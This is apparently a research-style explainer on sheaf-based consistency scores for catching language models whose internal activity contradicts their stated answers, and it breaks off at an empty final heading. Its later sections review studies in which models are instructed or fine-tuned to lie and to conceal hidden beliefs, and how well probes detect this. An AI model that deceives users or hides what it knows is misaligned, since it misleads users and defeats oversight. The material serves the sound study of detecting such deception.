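# Detecting disagreement between the parts of a language model with sheaf-based consistency measures

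## Parts of a language model and how they can disagree

Sheaf-based consistency measures score how much several sources of data about the same thing disagree. Mathematicians developed them for sensor networks, such as the radars, radio receivers and satellites that a search team might use to find a missing aircraft. A newer idea is to apply them to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The numbers inside a model can indicate one answer to a question while its text gives another, and a person who reads only the text cannot tell. Scoring disagreement among the model's parts might flag those answers.

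A language model's answer can disagree with its internal activity. For example, a model might answer "No" when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, even though measurements of its internal activity point to yes. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports a real case with the answers reversed. Asked whether Sting is a police officer, a model gave high probability to "yes", while a classifier applied to its internal activity correctly favoured "no".

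### From text to a stated answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state.

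Two operations do the revising. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, which is how the vector at the end of the question comes to depend on "Canberra" and "Australia". A multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each token separately, then transforms what is there. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the hidden state after layer $\ell$ as a running total. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

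$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + p_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $p_k$ are what attention and the perceptron add at layer $k$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The program uses these to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

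The stated answer is what the model writes in its output. For a yes/no question, this is usually one word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, put 1,200 yes/no questions about logical deductions to a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). When the model could reply freely, 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Anyone building a check must decide how to treat such replies, because a missing answer is not a contradictory one.

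### Instruments for reading the parts

The logit margin is the difference between the output scores for two candidate answers, here "yes" minus "no". It is $m = u \cdot h_L$, where $h_L$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the matrix row for "yes" minus the row for "no". If the program picks whichever of those two words scores higher, the sign of $m$ determines the stated answer. In the Canberra case, $m$ would then be negative. Margins of −0.1 and −8 both produce "No", so the stated answer doesn't show the size of the margin.

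A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the hidden states a model computes before its output. To build one, a researcher collects statements already labelled true or false, runs the model on each, and saves the hidden state $h$ at some layer. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. The model itself does not change. Applied to "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a probe might return a probability of 0.9.

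High accuracy shows that a probe can read the information from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, or that the probe may have learned to detect something merely correlated with the property. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so careful researchers train a second copy on random labels and report how much better the real one does. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered correct answers to arithmetic questions that the model got wrong, but the hidden states also contained the numbers in the question, so the probes may have learned to do the arithmetic themselves. A truth probe could similarly learn which statements sound familiar instead of which are true.

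The logit lens is a shortcut that needs no training. It applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. Lincroft and colleagues describe it as an approximation because a later layer may replace the token that ranks highest at layer 10.

Researchers often compare these instruments by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector of conflicts gives two conflicted answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The conflicted answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a conflicted and a sound answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

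AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can be high even when every decision is the same. In an extreme example from Villuri and colleagues, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although the right answer to half of them was "no". Yet its logit margin had an AUROC of 0.887, because the margin was usually larger when "yes" was right but never dropped below zero. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was the result of a badly placed cut-off, which is worth ruling out before using a probe.

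### Four kinds of disagreement

"The model disagrees with itself" can mean at least four things, and a test for one of them can miss the others entirely.

Internal evidence that points against the stated answer matters most to users, because they see only the answer and the hidden evidence may be correct. In the clinical study *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), one model's replies caught only 65 of 144 hazards, despite what the title calls near-perfect internal representations. Testing for this kind of conflict requires access to the hidden states, labelled examples for training a probe, and attention to how confident the probe and the output are. Liu and colleagues distinguish cases where the probe is unsure and the output is confidently wrong, which they call confabulation, from cases where the two confidently contradict each other. They also describe a pattern in which the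 probe does better on some questions and the output on others. Confident contradictions were rare on two of their three datasets, so a check that only counts mismatches would mostly find cases where one side was nearly undecided.

One layer can also disagree with another. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models to count letters, such as the number of i's in "distribution". Probes could read the correct count from early and middle layers, but a few components near the end of the network lowered its probability. Conflict between layers can help someone find where an answer went wrong. It matters little to a user in itself, because later layers are supposed to revise earlier ones, and the logit lens often decodes early layers into words with no apparent connection to the final answer. A test therefore has to distinguish the loss of a settled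 answer from ordinary revision, and I don't expect a simple comparison of neighbouring layers to do that.

A model's parts may disagree even when its layers show no sign of conflict. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) traced answers through the layers of three models on prompts where a user voices a right or a wrong opinion. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two conditions was widest at the last layer. It did not peak mid-network and then decline, which would have suggested that later layers were overriding a correct answer.

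A simpler test is to ask the same question in different wordings. "Is Canberra Australia's capital city?" should get the same answer as the original question, and anyone who can run the model can check whether it does. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 models with factual and mathematical questions. They switched off random sampling so that chance could not explain the differences. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases got conflicting answers. It is hard to make sure that paraphrases mean the same thing. The researchers filtered theirs with two automatic checks, and human annotators then agreed that the questions matched in 92–98% of cases.

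Logically linked questions can require different answers. A model that gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a 0.8 chance of being true should give it a 0.2 chance of being false, so that the two add up to 1. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measured how far models departed from that rule and found that the departure was larger than the effect of rewording alone for every model, with or without evidence in the prompt. With evidence, 215 of 288 answer pairs from a Qwen model and 210 of 288 from a Llama model were exactly consistent. The paper also warns against averaging signed errors, because the errors from a pair that adds up to 1.2 and another that adds up to 0.8 would cancel out and make the model look perfectly consistent.

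Conflicts between wordings and between linked answers matter to users because either can lead two people to act on opposite advice. But passing one test is little evidence that a model will pass another. The small model that always answered "yes" kept doing so when Villuri and colleagues reversed the order of the options, so it looked perfectly stable. It also answered "yes" to hundreds of conclusions and to their opposites, which a test of linked questions would catch. A model that denied in every wording that Canberra is Australia's capital, and consistently affirmed that some other city is, would pass both tests. Only comparing its answers with its hidden states could expose the conflict, if there is one.

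### Ignorance and lying

The parts of a model can agree on a false answer. Suppose we ask a model whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and its probes, its logit margin and its stated answer all favour yes. A consistency check would find no disagreement, so a low disagreement score should never count as evidence that an answer is true.

A model that doesn't know the answer can also give no clear reading. In a second task, Villuri and colleagues asked the 0.6-billion-parameter model where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The probe's AUROC was 0.58 and the margin's was 0.54, so there was almost nothing inside the model to recover.

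A model can answer wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use a fact it has, and the remedies differ. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked models each question six times. If the right answer never appeared, they classed the model as lacking the knowledge. If it appeared every time, they changed the prompt and looked for questions that the model now got wrong. They then added an instruction to be factual and precise. Depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt, this corrected between 9% and 51% of errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly. It never corrected more than 3.2% of the errors that came from missing knowledge, for which a model needs an outside source or needs to decline to answer.

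*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives without pressure, provided that the answer stays the same across repeated and related questions. The benchmark does not measure intent separately; its prompts describe situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) likewise uses the word only when the model has the true answer and an instruction or incentive to give a false one.

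A disagreement score could at most detect a mismatch between belief and statement. Liu and colleagues label confident contradictions between probe and output "deception", but they keep the word in quotation marks and make no claim about intent. That caution is sensible, because the model that answered "yes" 1,200 times often had internal evidence that contradicted its answers, and a misplaced threshold explains most of those contradictions.

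### Treating the parts as sensors

The proposal is to treat parts of the model as sensors reporting on one fact, write down how their reports should relate, and measure how far the actual reports depart from that. It borrows from the mathematician Michael Robinson, whose *Sheaves are the canonical data structure for sensor integration* (2016) works through a simulated search for a crashed airliner. A satellite image gives a position, while two radio receivers give compass bearings. A position can't be compared directly with a bearing, but simple geometry converts it into the bearing each receiver should report, which can be compared with the actual one. A sheaf is the mathematical object that holds the possible readings and the conversions between them. In the Canberra case, the sensors might be probes at two layers, the logit margin, the stated answer, and the answers to a reworded and a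 negated version of the question. After conversion to a common scale, most of these should match, while the answer to the negated question should be the reverse. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (Grant and Wang, 2026) builds a sheaf from the hidden states of paraphrased sentences. As of December 2026, though, there appears to be no published test of whether a sheaf score can pick out answers that a model holds but does not state.

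Treating the parts of a model as sensors assumes that somebody knows how their readings should relate. Robinson could get the conversions between his sensors from geometry. Logic determines how the answers to a question and its negation should relate, but no comparable law determines what a probe's reading of 0.7 at layer 12 should become at layer 24. Whoever builds the sheaf has to estimate that from data, and a bad estimate will look exactly like a disagreement inside the model.

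The other assumption, that the sensors do not all fail together, seems to me less likely to hold. Robinson credits the large improvement in his cleanest simulation mainly to errors that were "independent and unbiased". Two radio receivers in different cities can come close to that, but two layers of a transformer cannot, because each hidden state is the previous one plus whatever the new layer adds. Probes trained on the same labelled statements may also share their mistakes. If an early layer brings in the wrong fact about Canberra, every later reading can inherit it, in which case the check will show perfect agreement on a false answer.

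## Evidence that models hold answers they do not state

A check for internal conflict is worth building only if conflicts occur and simpler tools miss them. Several studies from 2026 report large gaps between what a probe can decode from a model's hidden states and what the model writes. Most of these gaps shrink, but few disappear, when the probe is compared with a stronger baseline than the written answer.

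### Medical hazards missing from the written answer

The clinical study *Interpretability without actionability* tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. The model replied in free text, and a program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". By this measure, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). The researchers also trained a probe at each of the model's 28 layers to separate hazardous from harmless cases, and tested each probe on cases it had not been trained on. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982.

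The paper reports a 53-point gap between knowledge and action by subtracting the detection rate of the model's answers (45.1) from the probe's AUROC (98.2), but these are different quantities. The detection rate is the share of hazards flagged at one cut-off, regardless of false alarms, whereas AUROC covers every possible cut-off and takes false alarms into account. If a model flagged every patient, its detection rate would be 100%, and the same subtraction would show no gap even with a perfect probe, although the model's answers would be useless.

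A fair comparison of the written output and the layer-23 probe uses the same measure for both. The output correctly cleared 216 of the 256 harmless cases, and its overall accuracy was 281 out of 400, or 70.25%, only slightly above the 64% it would have got by calling every case harmless. The probe's accuracy was 96.25%, which is 26 points higher. The output can also be given an AUROC by scoring each flagged case 1 and each unflagged case 0 and counting ties as half. This AUROC equals the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases cleared, (0.451 + 0.844)/2, or about 0.65, which is 0.33 below the probe's.

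Even that gap is partly due to the measurement. The program missed advice written in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A broader list of phrases raised the detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%, reclassifying about half of the 79 missed hazards as detected.

The probe's score may also overstate what the model knows. A probe at the earliest layer already scored 0.96, before the network had done much processing, which suggests that the vocabulary of a case strongly indicates whether it is hazardous. The probe could also use the source of the text as a shortcut. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages about patients. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Scoring the probe separately on the two sources would show how far it relies on this shortcut.

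### What the logit margin already shows

Villuri and colleagues compared a probe with the logit margin and the stated answer. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model that always answered "yes", a probe at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.964 and the margin reached 0.887. The stated answers had an AUROC of 0.5 because they were all the same. The 1,200 logic questions came from 30 logical structures, and the probe was tested on each structure after training on the other 29, so it could not succeed by memorising particular arguments. The margin achieved more than four-fifths of the probe's gain in AUROC over the stated answer, without any training or access to earlier layers.

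The model lost the verdict at the last step because its cut-off was misplaced, with the average margin 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the cut-off, which requires fitting only one number, raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect on accuracy (81.4%) and brought the average margin back to about zero. Across 90 combinations of model, question wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

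Some hidden knowledge remains after this correction, but the amount is small in larger models. The probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of them. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right. A check that flagged every mismatch between this probe and the stated answer would catch 52 of the 82 errors and raise about 30 false alarms.

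The probe's lead over the margin was larger on a task that the smallest model could only partly do. On a shorter version of the ant puzzle, with two or three moves instead of four to six, the probe's AUROC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587. This task looks like a better place to test a new detector than the logic questions, where the larger models' margins are already close to perfect.

The margin can also fail in a way that changing the cut-off cannot fix. In some prompts, the researchers asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. The model had evidently separated valid conclusions from invalid ones but attached the wrong letters. Comparing a truth probe with the stated answer should expose this kind of error.

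These results all come from questions with one-word answers. When models wrote their own conclusions, the evidence for hidden knowledge was much weaker. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947 under the stricter marking scheme, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize from the text alone.

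### Whether the evidence belongs to the model

A probe that predicts a model's errors might only be detecting that a question is hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus*, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma), three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be right from its hidden state at the last token before it began answering. They then trained other probes to predict the same outcome from the hidden states of a different model reading the same question.

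On the full test sets, other models' hidden states usually predicted a model's success as well as its own did. This may be because the models tended to succeed and fail together, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Anything that predicts Gemma's success will mostly predict Llama's too. So the researchers looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states gave the better prediction in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was modest, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers, when the comparison included a fourth, larger model. On mathematics problems, a model's own hidden states had no advantage.

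The factual advantage first appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, so probes at very early layers probably add little that is specific to the model. These probes predict errors from the question, but they do not show that the model holds the correct answer, because a model can register that it is likely to fail without having a better answer.

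The text of a question may also explain a probe's success. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell if a request requires outside information, further processing such as a calculation, or a change to something in the world, such as a booking. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, probes got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of 920 requests. When asked to answer in words, with definitions and four examples, the same models scored only 54.4–69.5%.

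The probes, though, were trained on 1,600 labelled requests. Simple classifiers trained on only the text of the same requests scored 83–86%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was 26 points more accurate than the stated answer, and the best text classifier was 18 points more accurate. Most of the apparent gap can therefore be reproduced by training on labelled examples, without access to the model. Better evidence comes from 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the figure the user wants. On these, the probes' accuracy fell to 58–62% but the text classifiers' fell to 36–39%, so the hidden states held information beyond the vocabulary of the requests. The paper cautions that a trained probe and a fixed prompt are different forms of access, and that other prompts might elicit better answers from the models.

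### Detectors that need no labels

Labels are expensive, and for questions that nobody can answer reliably they do not exist. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a way to train a probe without them, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and takes the model's hidden state for each. A probe assigns the two statements probabilities of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training looks for the probe that minimises

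$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would be satisfied by a probe that always returned 0.5, so the second term penalises a probe that finds neither statement unlikely. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0.25.

This is a forerunner of the sheaf proposal because it specifies how two internal readings should relate and penalises departures from that relation. However, truth is not the only property that reverses between a statement and its negation, so a probe that tracked what most people believe could satisfy both terms equally well. Swapping the two probabilities also leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*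 (2024) explains that the most prominent difference between the two statements is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The method removes this difference and then assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge, which may be wrong.

A recent successor, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026), measures whether such a probe stays consistent when the statement itself changes. It pairs harmful statements with safe ones, often by adding or removing "not", and appends "Yes" and "No" to each. One of its two measures, the contradiction index, multiplies the probabilities for the two "Yes" versions, does the same for the two "No" versions, and adds the results. If the probe gives both "Yes" versions 0.9 and both "No" versions 0.1, the index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, a clear contradiction. If the harmful statement's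 two probabilities are swapped, the index is 0.18.

The researchers tried this on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.322 on average, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by only 0.073. The measure therefore seems to respond to negation and not just to an extra word. But only 28% of the larger models' layers separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy. The researchers also did not compare the probes with the models' stated answers, so they did not show that their measure of internal contradiction finds concealed answers.

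*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) presents another competing method, which needs no hidden states. It compares a model's direct answer with one built from sub-questions. To check the answer to "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", a program can ask who was President at the time, then ask who that President's wife was, and see whether the result matches the direct answer. The name comes from operads, mathematical structures that describe how operations can be composed.

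Across twelve models and four question datasets, models with higher consistency were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. For individual questions, the new score was tested alongside self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how often they agree. Adding the new score to self-consistency with three samples improved the AUROC for predicting correct answers by 0.092 to 0.164. The paper calls this an equal-cost comparison because each method needs three calls to the model, but the combination needs six. The gains over self-consistency with ten samples were smaller but still positive on all four datasets.

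The method is also only partly label-free. In the main experiments, people supplied the sub-questions, and the researchers learned the weights for the two scores from graded answers by the other eleven models. The method detects likely errors, but it misses cases where a model makes the same mistake by both routes or lies consistently, because the answers match. The result is still encouraging for sheaf-based measures in one way, since it shows that a comparison based on the structure of a question can add information that repeating the question does not.

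### Probes for deliberate lies

All the conflicts so far could be honest mistakes. To study lying, researchers either instruct a model to lie or fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) to do so. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) did both in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. For the instructed lies, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then told it either to be honest or to lie. They repeated this with 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

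They also fine-tuned 13 models to keep a secret. One behaved as though the user were a woman but denied having any information about the user's gender. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This filter matters because a model that has merely learned to repeat a falsehood may have no internal conflict to detect. When the researchers surveyed seven earlier families of models trained to lie, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

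Three of their detectors use the model's hidden states or output logits. The Apollo probe, from 2025, reads the hidden states of the reply. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state at the model's yes/no answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector is a classifier whose inputs are the logit margins of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions asked after the reply. The table gives median scores on instructed lies and on the fine-tuned models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

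| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's accuracy dropped almost to chance, but its AUROC stayed at 0.75. It still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a cut-off chosen on ordinary replies no longer separated the two. In the original report on this probe, it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

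A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the written reasoning, had the highest balanced accuracy on the fine-tuned models, 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

Probes also transfer poorly from one kind of lie to another. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four models. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. In 6 of the 30 pairings of training and test data, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank honest replies above lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence for one cause: a linear probe can confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar internal activity.

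One part of the benchmark comes close to isolating hidden knowledge. In it, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though it has been shown to know it, and its denial can be word for word the same as an honest one. Llama replied "I do not know the answer." in 78 lies and 112 honest replies. To tell them apart, Al Zami and colleagues collected 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and inserted the same scripted denials after each. They then scored new replies along the direction given by the difference between the two groups' average hidden states.

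This knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama's identical denials and 0.840 on those of a Mistral model. The researchers also scored 1,000 random directions, which give a better baseline than 0.5. The top 2.5% of these exceeded 0.733 on Llama and 0.755 on Mistral. The knowledge direction only just beat the random ones on a Qwen model, and did not beat them on a Gemma model, which had just 34 lies to test. The lies and the honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the topic. With false alarms allowed on 1% of honest replies, none of the six detectors the researchers compared caught half of the lies on any model, so none would yet make a dependable alarm.

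### What a sheaf score has to beat

A sheaf score would combine several readings of this kind, so it has to outperform the best single reading. At a minimum, it has to beat one good probe, with its layer chosen without looking at the test data, and the logit margin with its cut-off corrected. It should also beat an ordinary classifier given the same readings. Otherwise, any improvement over a single reading might come from the extra inputs rather than the sheaf's structure.

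Detectors may work better if they read more than one layer. Cooney and colleagues extensively tuned single-layer detectors, but on one of the stronger open models the best reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on instructed lies. They suggest trying probes that span several layers, among other approaches.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of methods to compare the sheaf with. On logic questions put to an 8-billion-parameter model, the margin scores 0.980 and the probe 0.989, which leaves a sheaf little room to improve. The short ant puzzles, the identical denials and the models fine-tuned to lie leave much more. The score on any test should come with a count of false alarms. For the 4-billion-parameter model on the logic questions, a single probe already finds 52 of 82 wrong answers with about 30 false alarms. A sheaf that needs several probes would have to find more errors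 or raise fewer false alarms.

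## Scoring disagreement with a sheaf

Three readings from the Canberra question show how a sheaf score works. A probe at a middle layer gives a 0.9 probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a probe at a late layer gives 0.8. The model's output gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1, so the model answers "No".

### Building the sheaf

The method starts with a graph that has a node for each reading and an edge between any two nodes whose readings are to be compared. With three readings and every pair compared, the graph is a triangle.

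Hansen and Ghrist (2018), in *Toward a Spectral Theory of Cellular Sheaves*, define sheaves on graphs. Every node and edge has a stalk, the space of possible data there. Every node also has a restriction map for each of its edges, a linear function that converts the node's data into the form used for comparison on that edge. In the Canberra example, all six stalks are the real numbers, and all six restriction maps are the identity map, which leaves a number unchanged. This is called a constant sheaf.

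An assignment adds readings to the sheaf, in this case $x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1)$. An assignment is a global section if the two converted readings match exactly on every edge. For the constant sheaf on a triangle, that means three equal numbers, such as (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Real readings almost never match exactly, so a check has to measure how far they are from matching.

Stalks can be more general than vector spaces. *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces* (Robinson, 2020) requires only a distance within each stalk and continuous restriction maps. A stalk could then be the set "yes", "no" and "no clear answer", with a distance of 1 between any two of them, which would allow for replies that contain neither "yes" nor "no". The consistency radius and the consistency filtration work in this setting, but the Laplacian and cohomology need vector spaces and linear maps.

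### Disagreement energy and consistency radius

For an edge $e$ from node $u$ to node $v$, the difference between the converted readings is

$$(\delta x)_e = F_v x_v - F_u x_u,$$

where $F_u$ and $F_v$ are the two nodes' restriction maps for that edge. Reversing the direction of the edge changes only the sign. The matrix $\delta$, called the coboundary, turns all the node readings into all the edge differences at once. With the nodes in the order middle probe, late probe, output, the calculation is

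$$\delta x = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.8 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 \\ -0.8 \\ -0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two probes differ by 0.1, and the output differs from them by 0.8 and 0.7. The disagreement energy is the sum of the squares, 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.14. The sheaf Laplacian $L$ gives the same number directly from the readings:

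$$\|\delta x\|^2 = x^\top L x, \qquad L = \delta^\top \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry of the vector $Lx$ is the sum of one node's signed differences from its neighbours. In this example, $Lx$ is (0.9, 0.6, −1.5). The output's entry is the largest in magnitude, so the output contributes most to the disagreement.

Repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of $Lx$ from the readings moves them towards a global section. *Sheaf theory* (Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues, 2025), a review of the subject's uses in machine learning, describes this process as heat spreading through the sheaf. On the triangle, subtracting a third of $Lx$ reaches (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) in one step. A search team that wants one best estimate of a position can use such a compromise. It is much less helpful for finding concealed answers, because 0.6 hides the conflict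 between the probes and the output.

The consistency radius is the largest of the differences, 0.8, while the energy sums over all the comparisons. If the late probe had read 0.5 instead of 0.8, the radius would still be 0.8, but the energy would fall to 0.96.

The energy also depends on the number of nodes. If ten probes all read 0.9 and the output read 0.1, the energy would be 10 × 0.64 = 6.4, compared with 1.28 for two such probes. Dividing by the number of edges gives the average squared difference, which would fall from 0.43 with two probes to 0.12 with ten, because most of the 55 edges in the ten-probe graph join probes that agree. The radius is 0.8 in both cases. Using the energy therefore requires either a fixed graph or a separate threshold for each graph.

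Published radii differ in scale. Robinson assigns a value to each edge as well as to each node, and measures how far each converted reading is from the edge's value. For readings of 0.9 and 0.1, the best edge value is the midpoint, 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.4. Robinson calls the largest pairwise difference a diameter and proves that it is between one and two times the radius. *A Sheaf Theoretical Approach to Uncertainty Quantification of Heterogeneous Geolocation Information* (Joslyn, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard deviation of the readings that meet on an edge, which is also 0.4 for 0.9 and 0.1. A threshold copied from one paper to another could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. Below, "radius" means the largest pairwise difference unless identified as Robinson's.

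Robinson's 2020 paper also allows the radius to be computed as the square root of the summed squares instead of the maximum. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the square root of the disagreement energy. Robinson's September 2024 lecture slides, *Practical Systems Modeling in Categories using Sheaves*, compare the consistency radius to the residuals of a linear regression, which are the gaps between the data and the fitted line. The comparison is a good one because a large value of either can mean that the data or the model is wrong.

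### What the restriction maps add

With identity maps, the disagreement energy is just the variance in another form. The three readings have a mean of 0.6 and deviate from it by 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.38, and three times 0.38 is 1.14. The same holds for any number $n$ of readings when every pair is compared:

$$\sum_{i<j} (x_i - x_j)^2 = n \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

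The radius is also a familiar quantity, the highest reading minus the lowest. If the graph leaves out some pairs, the energy is no longer a multiple of the variance, but $L$ is still the ordinary graph Laplacian. Hansen and Ghrist note that the sheaf Laplacian reduces to the graph Laplacian for a constant sheaf. An experiment that uses only identity maps can therefore show that the spread of the readings is informative, but not that using a sheaf adds information.

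Changing the maps can change the amount of disagreement measured among the same three numbers. Suppose the reading of 0.1 comes from asking whether it is true that Canberra is *not* the capital of Australia. A 0.1 chance that the negation is true matches a 0.9 chance that the statement is true, so there is now almost no conflict. The conversion from $p$ to $1 - p$ is not linear, but it becomes linear if we subtract 0.5 from every reading. The readings are then 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4, zero means undecided, and negation is multiplication by −1.

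If the negated question has −1 as its restriction map on both of its edges, its reading is converted to 0.4 for each comparison. The differences are then 0.1, 0 and 0.1, the radius is 0.1 and the energy is 0.02. The variance of the unconverted readings would be the same as before and would wrongly suggest a serious conflict.

Even this example doesn't strictly need a sheaf, because a program could flip that one reading at the start and compute the variance as usual. A sheaf is more useful when one node needs different maps on different edges. When Joslyn and colleagues tracked black bears, their radio receiver gave both the tracker's position and the bear's position relative to the tracker. One edge compares the tracker's position with a reading from the vehicle's GPS. Another adds the two positions and compares the sum with the reading from the bear's collar. The two edges use the receiver's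 data differently, so no single number could represent it in both comparisons.

A hidden state in a language model might play a similar role, since it can carry information about several questions at once. Building the sheaf would then require estimating a separate map for each comparison. But if every node holds a single probability that the same statement is true, there is little reason to expect a sheaf to outperform simpler statistics.

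### Finding the reading that disagrees

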